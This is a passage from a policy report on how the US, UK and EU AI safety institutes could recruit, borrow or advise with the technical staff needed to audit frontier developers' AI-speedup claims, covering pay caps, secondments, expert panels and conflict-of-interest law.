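Paying all five team members company rates would take more than half of the 2026 appropriation, which is too much for a centre with so much other work. But the economist and the data engineer don't have to come from an AI developer. If two machine learning researchers got the full senior package and the other three people got the federal maximum, the team would cost $3.3 million, or 12% of the requested budget. That is a lot to spend on evaluating one kind of claim, but it could be feasible.

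AISI could afford it more easily. Paying five people $976,000 each would use about 5.5% of its annual budget of roughly £66 million, before overheads, but its pay rules don't allow pay close to that level.

### The rules that set the limits

Most American federal employees are paid on the General Schedule, which had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025. The Executive Schedule, which covers a small number of mostly Senate-confirmed posts, went up to $250,600. NIST has its own pay-for-performance system with broader bands, but the General Schedule maximum still seems to apply. The top of the CAISI range is $2,000 above the 2025 maximum, which looks like the same cap after a 1% rise.

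Managers can add bonuses. Salvador and colleagues list performance awards of up to $10,000, or $25,000 with approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal employment rules, and annual staff bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval. Staff at the top of the scale can't receive the full 50%, because it would bring a $195,200 salary to $292,800, and total pay for General Schedule staff can't exceed $250,600. A 25% bonus would bring the total to $244,000, which is already close to that limit.

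AISI pays more than ordinary civil service rates by adding a technical allowance to a base salary. At Level 7, its highest advertised level, an allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base of £74,605. AISI can do this because the posts are outside the pay framework that the civil service uses for its digital and data specialists. The employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base alone, which at Level 7 is about £21,600 a year. The same percentage of base and allowance together would be £42,000.

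The allowance also doesn't protect staff from a pay freeze. Between the June and September advertisements, the Level 7 base rose by £3,080 and the allowance fell by the same amount, so the total salary stayed at £145,000. The only gain was about £890 a year in pension contributions. If AISI keeps doing this, its top salary will fall further behind the companies' every year, even though civil service pay is rising.

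The European Commission sets salaries by grade, and András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that its rigid scales leave little room to attract people from the private sector. The contract is also a weak offer for a researcher who would have to give up a permanent job. The posts planned for 2027 start with a one-year contract, which the Commission might not renew, and can run for up to six years. The Commission also reserves the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment, depending on its budget.

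### Ways around the limits

Direct-hire authority lets an agency recruit without most of the usual ranking rules when there is a severe shortage of candidates. OPM has approved it for technical AI jobs until 2028, and CAISI used it for the February advertisement. NIST told applicants that it would not rate or rank them or give preference to veterans. The authority has probably made hiring faster, but it doesn't raise pay. Salvador and colleagues think that attracting suitable candidates is now a bigger problem than selecting them.

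It also hasn't removed every odd requirement. Applicants for the CAISI post needed experience that demonstrated "customer service", and they couldn't use education to qualify. A recent machine learning PhD would have had to present their doctoral research as work experience, in a résumé of at most two pages.

Critical-position pay lets OPM approve a salary above the normal maximum for a particular post, and Salvador and colleagues suggest using it for AI roles. They were still suggesting this in March 2026, which implies that agencies had made little use of it for AI. Agencies may have a better chance of using it now, because the head of the agency that approves these exceptions is also one of the people responsible for the government's AI policy. In October, President Trump named OPM's director, Scott Kupor, as one of the leaders of a new task force on advanced AI, according to CBS News'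 *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

NIST also has authority to create senior scientific posts that pay more than the General Schedule maximum. IFP thinks CAISI would need them for senior researchers and team leaders. These posts would do more to provide senior roles than to narrow the pay gap, since even the $250,600 limit is about a quarter of a senior pay package at an AI company.

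Congress has sometimes exempted whole bodies from the ordinary federal pay scale. Bank regulators have set their own pay since 1989, which helps them compete with banks for examiners. Congress went further in 2002 when it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed companies, as a nonprofit corporation funded by fees on companies and brokers. Its employees aren't federal staff, and it has at times paid its board members more than $500,000 a year. Both models have supported permanent teams of examiners for decades, though it is hard to say how much of that was due to pay. Neither has to compete with share packages as large as those AI researchers receive, so copying their pay rules would close less of the gap for CAISSI.

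The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federally funded research centre that would work for the Commerce Department. An outside organisation would run it, as the California Institute of Technology runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and could hire without following civil service rules. A small version with dozens of researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Recent centres took about 18 months to set up. But freedom from the pay cap doesn't guarantee high pay. The Federation compares its proposal to the Software Engineering Institute, which has roughly 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That is around $186,000 per person including overheads, which is less than the federal maximum for salary alone. To attract people from AI developers, a new centre would also need a much larger budget per person.

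The most advanced proposal is a bill that would give the American centre a basis in law. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules on appointment and pay. Their basic pay could reach the Vice President's salary, which is under $300,000. This would be a useful rise for someone who would otherwise earn $197,200, but a senior researcher would still give up more than two-thirds of a $976,000 pay package.

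Fifteen people would be enough for the audit team and ten other specialists. At $300,000 each plus the overhead in IFP's estimate, they would cost $6.8 million of the $20 million a year the bill authorises, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed amendments to raise the $20 million to $100 million and remove the limit of 15, but withdrew both because he couldn't yet say what the right numbers were.

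Few people in Congress seem to object to the centre itself. Obernolte is also working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a broader draft that would combine the centre's legal basis with a plan to override many state AI laws, which could make the pay provisions depend on the outcome of a much bigger dispute. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Democrats as eager to investigate technology companies after winning both chambers in November, but without a clear AI policy plan yet. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will have to be reintroduced.

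Salvador and colleagues propose copying a Pentagon programme for "highly qualified experts" so that agency heads or their chief AI officers could each hire up to 20 AI specialists with flexible pay. Without a fixed pay ceiling, this could narrow the pay gap more than the House bill, but it would be politically difficult because legislators would have to explain why an AI researcher earns several times as much as a cabinet secretary. The researcher's colleagues might also want an explanation, since many of them would be doing similar work for a fifth of the pay.

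### Why some people accept less

AISI's job advertisements emphasize the work more than the salary. They offer early access to several companies' models, plenty of computing power, freedom to publish, and contact with the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Its transparency team can also compare the reasoning records of models from more than one developer, which a researcher at any one of those companies normally can't do. This is a scientific attraction that better-paying employers can't easily match, but it depends on the companies' goodwill, which AISI can't take for granted after Anthropic excluded it in September.

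Researchers seem to care about more than pay. Globes found that sought-after researchers in Israel also choose employers for the problems they would work on, the colleagues they could learn from and the computing power available. The Federation of American Scientists reports that many leading industry researchers have looked for university posts at drastically lower pay to get more freedom in their research. These are senior people, so the young may not be the only ones willing to take a pay cut.

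On balance, researchers still seem to be moving towards industry. Sanders and Schneier cite a model, based on data from nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than researchers ten years in with average citation counts. The two groups differ in both experience and citations, so we can't tell how much each matters. But a highly cited researcher with five years' experience is close to the ideal recruit for an audit team, and companies clearly want the same people.

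Other employers also offer a sense of mission. Salvador and colleagues note that many top AI researchers choose employers for their ideals and sense of purpose. A researcher who worries about AI risk can work on safety at a frontier developer for several times the government salary, or evaluate developers from a nonprofit such as METR. Government's distinctive offer is public authority, or at least the chance to influence people who have it. The EU AI Office should probably emphasize its legal powers more when it recruits.

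Many people in the United States are also interested in public service. The US Tech Force, a federal programme that places technologists in agencies for one or two years, attracted more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Expressing interest takes little effort, and the figure doesn't show how many of those people had worked at a frontier developer. Still, the response suggests that at least some technical people would consider working in government.

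Lower pay is probably easiest to accept at the start or end of a career. A new PhD who joins CAISI at the bottom of its range gives up about $270,000 a year compared with a typical company offer, while a senior researcher at the top of the range gives up almost $780,000. The new PhD may also have fewer commitments and can move to a company later. A senior researcher who has already sold valuable shares may no longer need a high salary. AISI has recruited senior people like Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind, although their finances aren't public.

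The researchers in between are difficult to recruit. They have enough experience to judge frontier work and have done such work recently, but many still have unvested shares. A government can't count on an appeal to duty to bring in several of them at once, though it may need only one or two.

### Whether pay is the main obstacle

Higher pay is easy to justify because the gap is very large and grows with seniority, and because the American government has already tried hiring faster without solving the problem. In Europe, Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but don't compete with what AI experts earn. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface cited higher pay as a reason European specialists leave for the United States.

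AISI is the best evidence that pay isn't the main obstacle to building a capable institute, because it has recruited much better than CAISI at nearly the same top salary. AISI's larger budget and lighter bureaucracy probably explain much of the difference. The local job market may also explain some of it, since £145,000 probably compares better with other offers in London than $197,200 does in San Francisco.

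Some barriers to hiring would remain however much a government paid. The EU citizenship rule would prevent the Commission from recruiting an American as contract staff even at a salary of $976,000. AISI's security requirements are lower for its red team than for its Strategic Awareness team. Red team candidates need a basic security check, and AISI strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorism check. Candidates for the EU posts also have to pass a computer-based multiple-choice test, which a researcher with three other offers has little reason to take.

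Political risk has done the clearest damage in the United States, where the administration dismissed the centre's director in April. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Representative Khanna (2026), a Democrat, identifies the director as Collin Burns, a respected AI researcher, and writes that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Burns's former employer. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, pay hadn't stopped the centre from recruiting an accomplished researcher to lead it. Anyone considering a job there now has to ask whether they could lose it because of where they used to work.

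Ordinary staff have reason to worry as well. New recruits to the CAISI post may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which their employment ends unless an official certifies in writing that keeping them is in the public interest. Officials may consider the agency's needs and interests as well as the employee's performance. To a researcher who has just forfeited $1.15 million in shares, a job that might end within a year looks much worse than a more secure one at the same salary. Low pay and political risk therefore reinforce each other, and a higher salary would partly be compensation for the risk.

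Pay seems to be a serious obstacle to hiring the recent frontier researcher and a much smaller one to hiring the rest of the team. AISI would probably gain most from permission to pay one or two people more than £145,000, since it already recruits well at lower levels. In Brussels, a higher salary would do little to help recruit candidates who are ineligible because of their nationality or who take another job while waiting to be hired. CAISI needs the pay exemption in the House bill, but a permanent director and a credible promise not to punish people for where they used to work might attract more applicants and would cost far less.

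## Borrowed staff: secondments, fixed terms and expert panels

A government that can't match a frontier developer's pay could borrow one of its researchers instead. In a secondment, the developer keeps the researcher's job open and often keeps paying them, so they give up far less than someone who resigns. But a researcher who expects to return to OpenAI in a few months has a reason to be careful about what they conclude in an audit, whether it concerns OpenAI or one of its rivals.

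### How a loan works

The UK Civil Service's *Civil Service Secondments* defines a person on inward secondment as someone who works for a department but stays an employee of the outside organisation throughout. The outside organisation usually goes on paying the salary, and the department refunds it. Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2026) notes that the department also pays VAT, because it is buying a service. Suppose a developer in London lends AISI a researcher on £300,000 a year for 12 weeks. The salary is about £69,000 and VAT at 20% adds £14,000, so AISI would pay roughly £83,000. That is a lot for 12 weeks, but AISI's top salary is £145,000, so it probably couldn't hire such a person at all.

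The host may also need consent from the Civil Service Commission or the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, according to the UK Civil Service's *GovXchange programme*. The Treasury would probably scrutinise a salary of £300,000.

Confidentiality is harder to settle than pay. The host imposes its own secrecy rules, but the secondee still owes the original employer a duty of fidelity, according to Personnel Today. If a secondee from Google DeepMind noticed, while helping AISI, that Google had counted abandoned experiments as successes, AISI would need to hear about it, but Google could argue that a loyal employee would have raised it internally first. The secondment agreement has to settle beforehand which duty takes precedence, and the original employer's lawyers may object to the terms.

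The return right is a promise that the secondee can have the old job back, or one with comparable pay, duties and seniority. It doesn't guarantee the next promotion or a place on the best project, so a secondee may worry about annoying the lender even without any threat. The lender can also often end the loan early. Under the main American scheme, either side can do so at any time, ideally with 30 days' notice. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, so a developer that disliked where a similar audit was heading could recall its researcher well before the end.

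Short loans would suit this work. Knowledge of daily practice at a frontier developer probably stays current for six to nine months, so most of a secondee's distinctive value to an institute comes in the first part of a year. The UK Civil Service offers loans of about 12 weeks for a single piece of work, which is long enough for an audit like METR's. AISI could borrow a different person for each audit instead of hiring one whose knowledge would go out of date. Part-time loans would keep that knowledge more current, because the secondee would spend the rest of each week working for the developer, but the secondee would find it very hard to keep the audit team's secrets separate from the developer's.

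### Who can lend to an American agency

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets federal agencies borrow people from state and local governments, universities, tribal governments and federally funded research centres. Other organisations can take part if an agency certifies them. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* lists the documents they must submit, including a letter from the tax authorities confirming nonprofit status. This requirement excludes for-profit companies, including the frontier developers. METR could probably qualify, since it is a nonprofit whose work bears on government. An agency's certification is permanent, and other agencies can accept it.

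The terms are flexible. A loan can last two years, with an extension of two more, and can be part-time. The agency and the lender agree who pays, and the agency may cover everything or nothing. If the agency gives the secondee duties made up for the project, instead of an established federal post, the lender goes on paying its own rate and can claim the money back. The Commerce Department's AI centre could apparently borrow a professor on $300,000 this way, although its own technical staff can't earn a salary above $197,200. An agency may even count consulting income as part of academic pay if the professor has to stop consulting for the duration. (An institute should ask who the clients were.)

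A secondee must have been an employee of the lending organisation for at least 90 days. Doctoral students working as research assistants aren't eligible, though some of them know the newest methods best. A secondee can run a project and assign its tasks but can't write colleagues' performance reviews. OPM also tells agencies not to offer secondees permanent jobs, so the centre couldn't use a secondment as a trial before hiring someone.

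Congress has also let the Defense Department borrow staff from companies. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, a company can lend staff for three months to two years, or up to four years in some cases. The company keeps paying them and can't bill the government for the cost. Secondees may not do inherently governmental work or see trade secrets or other nonpublic information that has commercial value to their own company. The more recent text in the U.S. Code's *Title 10* keeps both limits. A developer's compute records would be very valuable to a rival, so this law would stop the rival's secondee from reading them. Taken literally, it might also stop the developer's own secondee, because the records have commercial value to the developer too.

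The *PPTE Fact Sheet* (2026) from the Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, says Congress has exempted these secondees from the usual one- or two-year limits on contacting their former government office after they return to their employers. The department expects the exemption to attract better people. It would be a bad rule for evaluators, because a secondee could leave an audit team one week and represent the developer before that team the next.

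The AI centre belongs to the Commerce Department, so it can't use the Defense scheme. An exchange for technology staff once covered the whole government, with the same ban on commercially valuable information in the U.S. Code. The Partnership for Public Service's *Exchange Programs’ Ethics Guardrails* (2021) listed that exchange as inactive.

NIST also takes guest researchers, who work alongside its staff without becoming its employees. In December 2025 CAISI invited AI experts to contact it about federal jobs, guest research and collaborations with nonprofits. Its examples of possible work included studies of how much AI raises productivity on a range of tasks, which would be good practice for checking a speedup claim. CAISI has an office in San Francisco, so a guest from Berkeley or Stanford wouldn't have to move.

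### The US Tech Force

The US Tech Force, which drew 35,000 expressions of interest, lets companies lend people to civilian agencies. OPM aims to hire about 1,000 people a year. Most are early-career engineers, but it also wants more than 100 managers from partner companies, including OpenAI and xAI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). LawAI's *US Tech Force*, an analysis of the programme's legal and practical problems, also names Meta and Google's public sector business as partners, but not Anthropic. OPM lists the Commerce Department among the participants, so the department's AI centre could in principle borrow someone this way.

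Company employees who join the US Tech Force become federal employees after resigning or taking unpaid leave, and those on leave can return to their old jobs afterwards. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told reporters at the launch that they don't have to sell their shares (Nextgov/FCW, *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers*, 2025). Unvested shares were a bigger problem, because a criminal statute forbids federal employees to take outside pay for their government work, and shares that vest during the leave look a lot like outside pay. In *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, Kupor (2026) called this an existential challenge for the programme, since nearly all its intended recruits would have such shares.

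The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) largely removed the problem in March. The department's lawyers reasoned that the shares reward work the employee did before joining the government, and that the company would have let the shares vest on the same schedule during other kinds of leave. Their conditions were that a company should finish making any discretionary awards before it nominates people, and should give people on government leave no better benefits than it gives people on leave for other jobs.

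Taking leave while company shares keep vesting could greatly reduce the pay a senior researcher gives up to work in government. Take the company package of $976,000 a year, made up of $400,000 in salary and $576,000 in shares. In a government job at $197,200, with the shares still vesting, the researcher would receive about $773,000. The annual loss would fall from almost $780,000 to about $203,000, and Congress wouldn't have to change the pay scale.

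The lawyers based their opinion on a large, publicly traded company with many kinds of customer, and they did not consider shares in start-ups. Google and Meta fit that description, but OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies in March, so their employees would probably need separate advice.

A larger problem for audits is that OPM asked the Justice Department to assume that each person would stand aside from any matter affecting their own company. An OpenAI researcher on leave would have to stay out of an audit of OpenAI, and possibly one of Anthropic too, since a finding that slowed a competitor could raise the value of the researcher's OpenAI shares. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that advising the government on AI while owning AI stock "would have been a no-go" at the time.

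OPM also described the jobs as discrete technology projects rather than policymaking. LawAI notes that evaluating AI isn't on the programme's list of project types, but argues that it would fit and might attract better recruits. Building tests for the AI centre would probably fit, but deciding whether a company has crossed a safety threshold is much closer to policymaking.

Hiring has been slow. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* reports that 10 people had started work by May and about 60 by June. As the programme neared its first anniversary, Kupor put the number at about 500, half the goal for the first group. That total doesn't separate company nominees from other recruits, so it doesn't show whether a frontier developer has lent anyone to the AI centre. The best-known people to move from a developer to a government institute, such as Geoffrey Irving at AISI,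 joined as employees rather than on loan.

### Britain and the EU

UK Civil Service guidance encourages departments to use secondments and lists the private sector among the possible lenders. AISI could therefore already ask Google DeepMind to lend it a researcher, subject to security clearance. The main obstacle might be how other developers react. OpenAI, for example, could reasonably hesitate to share an unreleased model with an institute where a Google employee works.

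The European Commission borrows staff as seconded national experts (SNEs). According to its *SNE Privacy Statement*, they stay for six months to four years, or six years in exceptional cases, while their home employers keep paying them. Candidates need three years of relevant experience and at least a year with their current employer. The *SNE recruitment* (2026) notice limits eligible employers to public administrations and intergovernmental organisations, with exceptions for other public bodies. The *Commission decision laying down rules* also allows case-by-case exceptions for independent universities and research organisations. The Commission adopted these limits to protect its independence from private interests.

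Google can't lend staff to the EU AI Office, but a French ministry can, and a university might. This restriction protects the Office but limits the expertise it can borrow, since a national administration that employs somebody with recent frontier experience would probably rather keep them. The secondment scheme also covers the countries of the European Free Trade Association and some candidates for EU membership. Britain is in neither group, so AISI isn't an obvious lender.

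### Choosing a lender for one audit

Suppose a government wants to check developer A's claim that AI has doubled the speed of its research, and needs to borrow somebody for 12 weeks.

| Lender | Competence | Independence | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | Knows A's own systems | None | No new risk to A's secrets, but some to its rivals' |
| A rival developer | Current frontier practice | Not paid by A, but has a stake in the result | Very poor, since the secondee goes back to a competitor |
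| A university | Good on experiments and statistics, weaker on current practice | Usually good, apart from consulting and donated compute | Manageable, with limits on publishing |
| A nonprofit evaluator | Has done such an audit, in METR's case | Takes no fee, but needs A's cooperation | Good under the government's own security |
| Another government | Good at testing models, less used to company records | Good, apart from national interests | Secure, but sharing across borders is difficult |

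A researcher seconded from A could find the right job log in an hour, while an outsider might need a week. But the secondee's salary, shares and next promotion all depend on the company under audit. Secrecy is also a problem, because if they stay at the institute after the audit, they may see what it knows about A's competitors.

A researcher from a rival has equally recent knowledge and takes no money from A, but the rival still has a stake in the result. It benefits if A slows down because it has crossed a threshold, but it may later face any strict standard the audit sets. An institute couldn't easily correct for this bias because it wouldn't know which result the bias favored.

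Secrecy is a more serious objection to borrowing staff from a rival company. The secondee would take the kind of detail that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment back to an employer well placed to use it. Even under a confidentiality agreement, a researcher would still remember that an approach worked. Competition authorities might also object to one company's employee reading another's research plans.

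However, a rival's researcher could safely help the team write its list of requests before the audit begins. They know which records a frontier developer keeps and which numbers its managers watch, and they could help without seeing A's answers.

A university could supply most of the team, since it employs economists who know randomised trials and machine learning researchers who can tell a sound experiment from a weak one. Professors usually have little to gain from A's result, though some consult for developers or use computing power that developers donate. They are less likely to know how frontier researchers divided their time last month. Their careers also depend on publishing, so the institute would have to agree with them in advance on what they may publish afterwards.

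METR has done this job, and staff on loan from METR could work under a government's security instead of METR's own. But METR would still need A's goodwill for its next project. An institute would also get METR's opinion twice, from METR's public work and from the METR employee on its team, when it most needs somebody who can disagree with METR.

Evaluators from another government usually have security clearance and no shares in the company, but few are likely to have left a developer within the past year. Their nationality is a bigger problem, because OPM doesn't list foreign governments among the organizations that can lend staff under the IPA. The White House, which reportedly wanted American authorities to test new models first, is also unlikely to welcome a British official reading OpenAI's compute records. There should be fewer objections to an EU country lending staff to the Commission.

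An institute would probably do best to borrow the economist, the data engineer and one of the machine learning researchers, mostly from universities, and to hire the recent frontier researcher outright. Secondments are attractive because a company could lend the right person for that last post, but they help least with it, because the person would stay tied to the company throughout the audit.

### Explaining the data without judging it

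Developer A could still supply someone to explain its data while the audit team decides what the data mean. In a roughly similar arrangement, two Anthropic researchers helped METR, but METR was responsible for the conclusions.

This is safe for questions whose answers the team can check. An explainer might say what a column in the job log means or whether the system counts a restarted training run once or twice. The team can test the answer against the code or ask another employee separately.

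Other explanations effectively decide part of the verdict. One example is the share of research time that coding used to take. If coding becomes five times faster, estimating that share at 70% instead of 60% moves the researchers' overall speedup from just below two to above it, so someone with no vote could decide the result. The team should therefore estimate the share itself, from interviews with staff it has chosen and records it has sampled. It should also form a view before showing A a draft, so that A can correct factual errors without steering the analysis from the start.

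The explainer doesn't need to be on secondment for any of this. A temporary government post would give them a second employer with a competing claim on their loyalty, without adding to what they know about A. The audit team would find it easier to judge how much to trust an ordinary employee who openly speaks for the company.

A harder problem is that the explainer may answer every question honestly but never mention a failed experiment that would have changed the team's mind.

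### When Boeing's employees checked Boeing's aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, is a cautionary example. It has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees, known as authorised representatives, stayed on the company's payroll while acting for the FAA. This gave the FAA access to engineers who knew a new design far better than its own staff could. An AI institute might want a developer's researcher for the same reason.

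Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. In its final report, published in September 2020, the House Transportation Committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Four of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure. In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over who serves as a representative and forbade companies to interfere with representatives'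 work.

Regulators may sometimes be right to use a company's staff, despite the crashes. The FAA had delegated work for decades, and US passenger airlines went from February 2009 to April 2018 without a passenger dying in an accident. Many other things contributed to that record, but it suggests that delegation doesn't always fail.

The FAA's staff and representatives must approve an aircraft design against detailed written standards before the aircraft can enter service. Nobody has agreed on a standard for measuring research speed, so a secondee on a speedup audit would have more room to slant a judgement than a Boeing engineer had. The government would also find mistakes more slowly, since a wrong estimate of research speed doesn't cause a crash that investigators can examine. On the other hand, an audit team with one explainer could question every important answer, while the FAA couldn't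 follow everything that Boeing's many in-house representatives did.

Even so, the four representatives show why requiring honest answers isn't enough. A developer's explainer should have a written duty to volunteer evidence against the company's figure, and the company should promise not to punish the explainer for doing so. An institute without legal powers can ask for both as conditions of the audit, though it can do little if the company breaks its promise.

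### Experts who never join the staff

A government can also bring in experts for particular tasks without employing or borrowing them. The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office on general-purpose models. Under the Commission's 2025 rules, the panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Members must have relevant expertise and be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and they must keep what they learn confidential and publicly declare their interests.

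The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, but must show that it needs the information for its work. A panel worried about a speedup claim could therefore try to obtain the records behind it. The Commission would decide whether to demand them, and the panel would still have to connect research speed to a risk that the Act covers.

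The Commission can appoint independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to evaluate a model on its behalf. These experts can get access to source code, and they must meet the panel's standard of independence. This power covers only model evaluations, so the Commission would have to obtain staffing data and compute records through requests for information or interviews. An outside expert could then help the AI Office interpret the data and records, if the Office's confidentiality rules allowed it to share them.

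The independence rule excludes every current employee of a frontier developer. It may exclude some academics too, because some universities release models and can count as providers under the Act even if they give those models away. A researcher who resigned last month and kept no financial ties might qualify. Unless the Commission seeks out such people, it could appoint 60 distinguished experts and have nobody who knows how frontier researchers worked this year.

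Time also limits what a panel can do. METR's team put about 137 working days into its 11-week assessment. If five panel members each gave one day a week over the same period, they would contribute 55 days, about 40% as much, and would spend some of that time catching up on the previous week's work. They couldn't replace a permanent team, but they could each grade a sample of a developer's experiments independently before comparing notes. Members of expert committees often disagree about the quality of research, so five separate opinions would be a real improvement on the one or two that an institute's own staff could provide.

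## Evaluators with ties to the companies they judge

The EU can require its panel members to have no financial ties to any developer. An institute that hires a researcher straight from a frontier developer has to be more flexible, because the researcher usually has shares in the company, friends there and opinions about its rivals. Some of these ties can make it a crime for the researcher to work on an audit, while others are not covered by the rules.

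### How a tie can change the estimate

An evaluator can change the result of a speedup audit without lying. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on which reasonable analysis it used. Someone with an interest in the result could choose the convenient option each time, quite possibly without noticing, and defend every choice.

Vested shares are the most obvious interest. If an evaluator still owns $2 million of stock in developer A and the audit moves the price by 5%, the evaluator gains or loses $100,000, about half a year's pay at the top of CAISSI's range. The finding that would raise the price is harder to predict. Investors may welcome news that A's research has doubled its pace, but a high estimate could also take A over one of its own safety thresholds and slow it down. That would be expensive for a company with large financial commitments. The Tech Portal's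 *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's at about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A shareholder might therefore be biased in either direction, so colleagues couldn't simply correct for it.

Unvested shares probably have a stronger effect, because the company can still take them away. People who resign normally forfeit them, but someone on leave with a promised return may keep them, and so have a reason to accept whatever figure the company has published.

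Giving up shares removes the financial interest but may leave other biases. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September over AI safety, left after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he says he no longer gains from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer and Anthropic's main competitor, and he has publicly warned that AI could end humanity. A government evaluator in his position might accept evidence that AI speeds up AI research too readily, or might be unusually careful because critics would attack any exaggeration.

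A partner's job can matter more than the evaluator's own past ties, since the household may depend on the partner's future income. If the partner works at A, a finding that forces A to slow down could threaten that income, while a partner at B might benefit from the same finding.

Loyalty to former colleagues has subtler effects. An evaluator may ask an old teammate how much of the company's recent progress came from a new idea and how much from AI, and record the answer without checking it. Researchers may like to credit their own ideas, which would understate AI's contribution. A teammate who builds coding agents might overstate it. An evaluator who left the company on bad terms could distrust either teammate's answer.

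People who change jobs can stay hostile to their former employer's rivals. Coxon told Axios that he sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia of OpenAI" in the industry, which could help justify pushing ahead. An evaluator who had absorbed that attitude might underestimate OpenAI's progress, assuming that the company exaggerates it, or overestimate it, assuming that the company is racing ahead recklessly.

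### What American law forbids

The main American rule, section 208 of the federal criminal code, forbids executive branch employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular government matter that affects their own financial interests. According to an official ethics summary, *18 U.S.C. § 208*, the rule also covers the financial interests of the employee's spouse, minor child or general partner, any organisation the employee serves as an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee, and anyone with whom the employee is negotiating or has arranged a job.

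Giving advice counts as taking part, so the law covers an analyst who never signs the audit. Under the test in the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016), the matter must have a "direct and predictable effect" on the financial interest. An audit of A would almost certainly meet this test for somebody who owns A's shares. Shares in B are a harder case, because B might gain if the audit slowed A down, but several things would have to happen first. An ethics official could reasonably decide either way.

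An evaluator with a disqualifying interest can stand aside from the matter (recusal), sell the interest (divestment), or ask for a waiver. PolicyRisk's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* explains that the official who appointed the employee can grant a waiver in writing, in advance and after full disclosure. The official must conclude that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the employee's integrity, which would be difficult if an evaluator held $2 million in the company under audit. Small holdings are exempt without a waiver, but only if they are publicly traded shares, and usually only up to $15,000 when the company is a party to the matter.

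A wilful violation is punishable by up to five years in prison, but prosecutions seem to be rare. *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, from the federal case tracker TRAC, lists two in the 2026 fiscal year. The law probably prevents conflicts mainly through ethics officials, who tell people to sell their holdings or step aside before a project begins.

Section 209 bars a company or charity from topping up a federal employee's salary as payment for government work, and an employee who accepts the money also breaks the law. The section's title, in govinfo's *Bribery, Graft, and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), describes government salaries as "payable only by United States". A rich donor therefore couldn't close the pay gap by adding $300,000 to a CAISI salary. In March, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the ban didn't cover shares that a large listed company had awarded for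 earlier work to staff now on leave from it.

A separate regulation on impartiality applies when a company that employed an official in the past year is a party to a matter, even if the official has no money at stake. USDA's *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties* gives the example of an employee who left a firm two months ago, cut all ties and moved their retirement savings elsewhere. The employee still may not recommend the winner of a contract for which the firm is competing. The regulation also covers companies that employ close relatives. The text in govinfo (2021) mentioned a spouse, parent or dependent child, but the version CustomsMobile checked in August 2026 covers any child, so an evaluator whose adult daughter works at OpenAI now has to consider that too.

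The impartiality rule is less strict than section 208. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships*, an official whose impartiality a reasonable person would question should stay out of a matter unless the agency authorises them to take part. One of the Justice Department's sample authorisations notes that the matter was not pending at the official's old firm while they worked there. A researcher who had helped build the models behind A's speedup claim would have a weaker case for authorisation.

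The length of the restriction is a serious problem for audits. It lasts 12 months, but knowledge of daily practice at a frontier developer probably stays current for only six to nine. By the time a former employee of A can judge A without special permission, the most distinctive part of their knowledge is probably out of date. They could use it while it was current to audit B or C, if they held no shares that created a conflict of interest.

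A large parting payment from a former employer can lengthen the restriction. According to CustomsMobile, an official who has received a "covered payment" must stay out of that employer's matters for two years, unless the agency waives the rule. A covered payment is one above $10,000 that the employer decides to make after learning about the government job, outside its normal pay and benefits programme. If A let a departing researcher's shares vest early as a favour, the researcher could be barred from A's audits for an extra year.

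### British and European rules

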